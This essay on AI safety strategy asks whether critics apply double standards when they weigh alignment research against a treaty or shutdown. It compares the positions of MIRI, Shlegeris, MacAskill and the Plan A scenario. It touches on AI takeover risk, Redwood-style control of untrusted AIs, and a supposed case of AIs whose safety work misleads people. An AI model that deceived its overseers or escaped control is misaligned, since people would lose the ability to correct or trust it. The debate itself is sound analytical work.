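An alignment researcher can start work without anyone's permission, but a treaty needs the agreement of the leaders of at least two rival powers, whom most people worried about AI will never meet. Someone who is good at mathematics and bad at politics therefore has a strong reason to choose alignment.

Being better suited to technical work is a reason for someone to choose it over governance, but it has no bearing on whether treaties are a good idea. A programmer who can't perform surgery can still think hospitals are worth funding. Alignment researchers also depend on others, because companies have to adopt their methods.

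A single organisation can also exercise some kinds of restraint. For example, a leading company could use up its lead on safety work. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He adds that the pause would be short because the leading companies are only a few months apart.

Unlike a researcher, a funder can hire a diplomat as easily as a programmer. Carlsmith thinks a funder should therefore consider how much good additional effort would do, which can be quite different from the overall chance of success. Suppose a grant could raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 50.1%, or the chance of a workable treaty from 5% to 5.2%. If the two outcomes are equally good, the treaty grant does twice as much good, although the treaty is about a tenth as likely. These numbers are invented, and real ones might favour alignment.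 Carlsmith wants serious work on both, and disagrees with advocates who would give up alignment research to campaign for a ban.

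## The same charge against advocates of a treaty

Advocates of a treaty can apply a double standard too. Some critics think they demand near-certainty from alignment research but accept a treaty on little more than hope. This complaint became common after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments should agree to stop anyone from building one.

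A LessWrong reader compared this to warning the neighbours that drug cartels are about to fight a war on their street, and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. Asked for a better idea, the reader suggested a world government, or hunting down anyone who knew how to build advanced AI and refused to live without technology. This position was bleak but consistent, since the reader doubted that either would work.

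Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, objected because he is more optimistic. He called a global ban extremely unlikely, possibly harmful if governments did it badly, and a distraction from technical and governance work that people could do now. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10% and wants people to try everything that helps a little, including slowing AI down at the most dangerous stage. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work would be insufficient and only a global moratorium would make a real difference.

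### What they ask of alignment

Yudkowsky's strictest-sounding demand comes from an argument with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work out of AIs that people can't trust. Yudkowsky imagined someone raising a dragon in a city. Whatever the owner learns while the dragon is small has to remain true once it can burn the city down, and the owner can't practise on a dragon that size. Yudkowsky wrote that no clever plan for crossing this gap "avoids all risk that the generalization doesn't work as you hoped".

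Shlegeris agreed, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was making a much stronger claim, that the crossing would probably fail. If Yudkowsky required that a plan avoid all risk, he would have to reject MIRI's own plan. The halt is supposed to end with somebody building a superintelligence, and that project would have to cross the same gap.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he was not asking for provable alignment or for certainty that an AI wouldn't kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Shlegeris is stricter. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), his review of the book, he wrote that people should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low. The two disagree mainly about the odds. Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly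 35%.

MIRI has also asked for more than Yudkowsky did. In an explainer that Shlegeris and others criticised, its staff wrote that nobody should build superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that people could do so without destroying themselves. There is no scientific consensus that a treaty would work, and Scher warned an audience not to take his precedents to mean "We totally know how to do this."

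Alignment and the treaty both fail MIRI's standard, but there is a good reason to treat them differently. MIRI requires the consensus before anyone switches on a superintelligence, which may be impossible to undo, while a failed campaign for a treaty leaves the world roughly where it was. This reason supports the ban on building superintelligence, but it is weaker support for the restrictions on research, since an experiment on a modest model isn't irreversible either. MIRI needs a separate argument for those restrictions, and it has one in the danger that better algorithms would let cheats get around the limits on chips.

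### What they assume about governments

Yudkowsky and Soares are more generous to governments than to AI companies. On the book's website, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders who expected to die along with their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit it is uncertain whether leaders will come to believe this.

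One reader summed up the book's case against alignment in three claims: no plan works even on paper, a plan that did would probably fail on the first critical try, and people will race and skip the tests anyway. An optimist about alignment could answer the third claim the way Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about governments, by saying that companies would stop skipping tests if they understood the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that careful companies might still fail because of the first two claims, whereas a careful government only has to refrain from building something.

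Shlegeris's main complaint is that the authors move too easily from "superintelligence built today would kill everyone" to "superintelligence will kill everyone". By the time superintelligence arrives, researchers may have spent years working with AIs about as able as people, seen them misbehave, and used them for safety research. Shlegeris says the authors write almost nothing about whether this would change the odds. They treat politics differently, since their hopes for a treaty rest on it changing a great deal over the same years.

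The change might not help. One commenter expected the period to make matters worse, because companies would earn so much from AI that nobody could stop them. Another said that Shlegeris was counting on AIs to take the field from alchemy to a moon landing in about three years, and to succeed on the first attempt. The same commenter thought it too demanding to expect the authors to rebut the best plans for automated alignment, which Shlegeris himself said nobody had yet published. This seems right, although the authors could have said more about the general idea.

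Yudkowsky and Soares also make their treaty sound as though it depends on leaders accepting near-certain doom. They concede that a country might race if its leaders thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing them wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. MacAskill's estimate is near that 5%. But Grace's race game suggests that leaders wouldn't need to be nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. If extinction is ten times as bad as defeat, building alone stops being worthwhile at about an 8% chance of extinction, far below Shlegeris's 35%. So leaders who agreed with Shlegeris, and didn't accept the book's thesis, would already prefer that nobody built it. They would still need to know that their rivals weren't building it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

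### Backing a plan that will probably fail

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky didn't think governments were likely to do what he asked. Yudkowsky thought people should make a desperate effort anyway, because there were no "markedly-more-hopeful alternatives" and everyone would die if they failed. Bensinger added that some other long shots, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment, might be equally worth trying, and that Yudkowsky would want competent people to pursue all of them at once.

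In 2021 Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic. He thought that gaining significant time would take an effort on the scale of the Second World War, and that governments would never come close to it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, then pointed out that all advanced chips depend on ASML. Yudkowsky came to think that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control them. Such cooperation was still very unlikely, but he had changed his estimate in response to evidence.

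This defence largely clears Yudkowsky of the charge. He asks whether alignment research and a treaty would each improve the odds, rather than requiring research to be likely to succeed and a treaty only to be possible. An outside reader wrote in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that the strategy seems absurd on the surface, since MIRI expects doom and responds with a plan it knows probably won't work. But a plan that will probably fail can be the best one if the alternatives are even less likely to succeed.

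Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a treaty. The other figures here are also invented and describe a pessimist a little like Yudkowsky and an optimist a little like MacAskill.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI goes well without a treaty | 2% | 90% |
| Chance that AI goes well with a treaty | 50% | 95% |
| Overall chance if people campaign for a treaty | 4.4% | 90.25% |
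| The same, if campaigning lowers the no-treaty chance by one percentage point | 3.45% | 89.3% |

The campaign more than doubles the pessimist's chances. It would be worthwhile even if it completely ruined alignment research, because a 5% chance of a treaty that works half the time gives a 2.5% chance of success by itself. The optimist gains only a quarter of a percentage point, which a small side effect is enough to cancel. MacAskill has such a side effect in mind. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but the conversation failed because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea.

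Neither of these people is applying a double standard. They disagree about how hard alignment is, and calling the treaty unlikely wouldn't settle that, because both accept the same 5%.

Anyone who uses this defence has to let others use it too. MIRI wrote in 2024 that persuading governments would not be easy but was "the most viable path", and that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent disaster. If a treaty is worth pursuing with a 5% chance of success, MIRI can't dismiss a rival plan just because it is unlikely to succeed. It has to argue that the rival plan's chances are lower still, or that the plan would get in the way of a treaty.

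Soares meets this condition in his response to Plan A. He thinks a full shutdown "has a shot", in the words Zvi quotes, and that attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal". Both claims are modest, and he explains why he prefers the shutdown. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off, and that they would be unlikely to listen. But a shutdown would also require world leaders to accept that warning. He could reply that leaders find it easier to stay out of a race than researchers do to abandon a project that seems to be working. That is plausible, though leaders have found it hard so far.

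### One plan done well against another done badly

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, noticed a similar problem on the other side. He thought people were comparing a naive, clumsily executed shutdown with a savvy version of Plan A. He accepted that there were reasons to expect shutdown advocates to be bad at politics, but argued that anyone skilful enough to get Plan A adopted could use the same skill to campaign for a shutdown. He also thought that a world with Plan A fully in place would be only two or three steps from a shutdown, so it was odd to single out those last steps as impossible.

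A supporter of Plan A replied that their view didn't depend on this. They suspected that a shutdown was slightly harder politically but weren't sure, because a shutdown might appeal more to people who dislike technology, while Plan A involves automating much of the economy.

Both camps can make this mistake without noticing, because people know their own plan well enough to imagine how to rescue it but usually know the rival plan from its worst advocates. The remedy is to write down a good and a bad version of each plan, as below, and to compare only versions in the same column.

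| | Carried out well | Carried out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The halt holds until researchers understand alignment | The leaders stop, others catch up, and more countries race when it ends |
| Plan A | Guarded AIs do years of useful safety research | The AIs' work misleads people, or the deal collapses with far more chips in the world |
| Alignment research without a treaty | Companies use a short lead to align AIs that can align their successors | Companies skip tests because they are racing |

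MacAskill warns that a ban could be harmful if implemented poorly, but he compares it with a suite of agendas to which he attaches no such warning. Soares does the reverse when he imagines ordinary, stubborn people running Plan A and persuaded people running a shutdown.

Good versions of the plans also resemble each other more than their supporters expect. In the comments on Shlegeris's review, one person said they had never heard a realistic story in which things went well without something like coordination to hold back superintelligence for quite a while. Another offered a story that began with the American government and the leading companies trying to gain several more years for safety work. The first replied that this was an example of what they meant. Both commenters thought a lead of more than a year was only about 25% likely.

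Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had criticised drafts of Plan A, made a related objection in "Selective Optimism". According to Zvi's summary, Ngo argued that Plan A is an optimistic forecast and that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Scott Alexander acknowledged the optimism, writing in Astral Codex Ten that America in the scenario "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to.

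This matters because Plan A's supporters reject a shutdown partly because they think it would be unstable. If America made only good choices, perhaps a shutdown would last longer too. Their best answer is that Plan A gives people a reason to stay in the deal, because the economy keeps growing and the government pays out a rising dividend, whereas a shutdown requires governments to give something up for decades. That difference is relevant, and it would remain even if both plans were carried out equally well.

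A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thought Plan A was also optimistic about the two governments' joint decisions. Under the plan, each government can destroy the other's most valuable computing power if it thinks the other is doing something unsafe. The critic found no procedure for settling disputes before that point, and asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A member of the project answered that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure, and that even muddling through with open research would be a significant improvement on the present. The present is the right comparison, but the answer doesn't show how the two governments would avoid a crisis.

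The AI Futures Project calls its Plan A scenario a recommendation that is "plausible enough to aim for", and in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* its members agreed that it would never happen exactly as written. They also published a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Advocates of a shutdown could usefully do the same for their own proposals.

### Using the charge to avoid an objection

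Calling an objection an isolated demand for rigor is easier than answering it. Suppose a sceptic asks how inspectors would find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, and the advocate replies that nobody can prove alignment will work either. The reply may be true, but it doesn't explain how inspectors would find the cluster.

Zvi says in passing that he dislikes "Isolated Demands For Anti-Virality" when he discusses Ngo's advice to take the dates out of Plan A so that people would talk about the details instead of the year 2040. He doesn't mention any scenario whose dates Ngo was happy with, so he doesn't show that the demand is isolated. But he also answers the advice on its merits, arguing that readers would have mocked a scenario without dates and that a story of this kind needs them.

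A MIRI employee who posts as yams shows how to deal with an objection that people overuse. The objection was the compute overhang that Belrose had feared. In *yams's shortform*, the employee complained that critics treat it as a knockdown argument because it works so well against people who just say "stop until safety catches up". The advocates, in turn, prefer not to look at it. When a reader defended one version, in which governments pause only after AI causes mass unemployment, yams listed what would have to be true:

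- Mass unemployment is by far the likeliest cause of a pause.
- An AI that causes it is very close to automating AI research.
- The pause lasts long enough for the world to build many more chips.
- It is too short for safety researchers to make real progress before better algorithms defeat it.

The reader thought the first two were likely and was much less confident of the others. Within a few paragraphs, both of them learned where they disagreed. If yams had simply accused the reader of inconsistency, the reader would probably have defended themselves instead of discussing the question about chips.

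People also misuse the charge by accusing others of a strict standard they never set. Shlegeris told Bensinger that MIRI staff often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as a claim that Y guarantees a good outcome. Bensinger had just published a reply suggesting that MacAskill was more or less telling governments to sit back. MacAskill answered that he favoured government monitoring of compute and had written about the need to slow the most dangerous stage. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, though he still thought MacAskill's short review would mislead most readers. He said he should have put the apparent tensions to MacAskill as dilemmas and asked which side he chose.

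A fair accuser can avoid most of these mistakes by going through four steps:

1. **Name the person**, and quote the strict demand and the lenient one with their dates.
2. **State the standard** in words the person would accept. Shlegeris had asked AI models whether Bensinger's summary of MacAskill was fair, and they thought it wasn't. He suggested that Bensinger try this himself next time.
3. **Show that the person's favoured alternative fails the same standard**, assuming that people carry out both plans equally well.
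4. **Look for a relevant difference**, and look for it as hard as the person's friends would.

The second step is easier if critics commit to their standards early. Yams came to appreciate reviewers who said what they wanted from the book before they read it, because their later judgements could be checked for consistency. Other reviewers might have made the opposite complaint if the authors had made the opposite choice.
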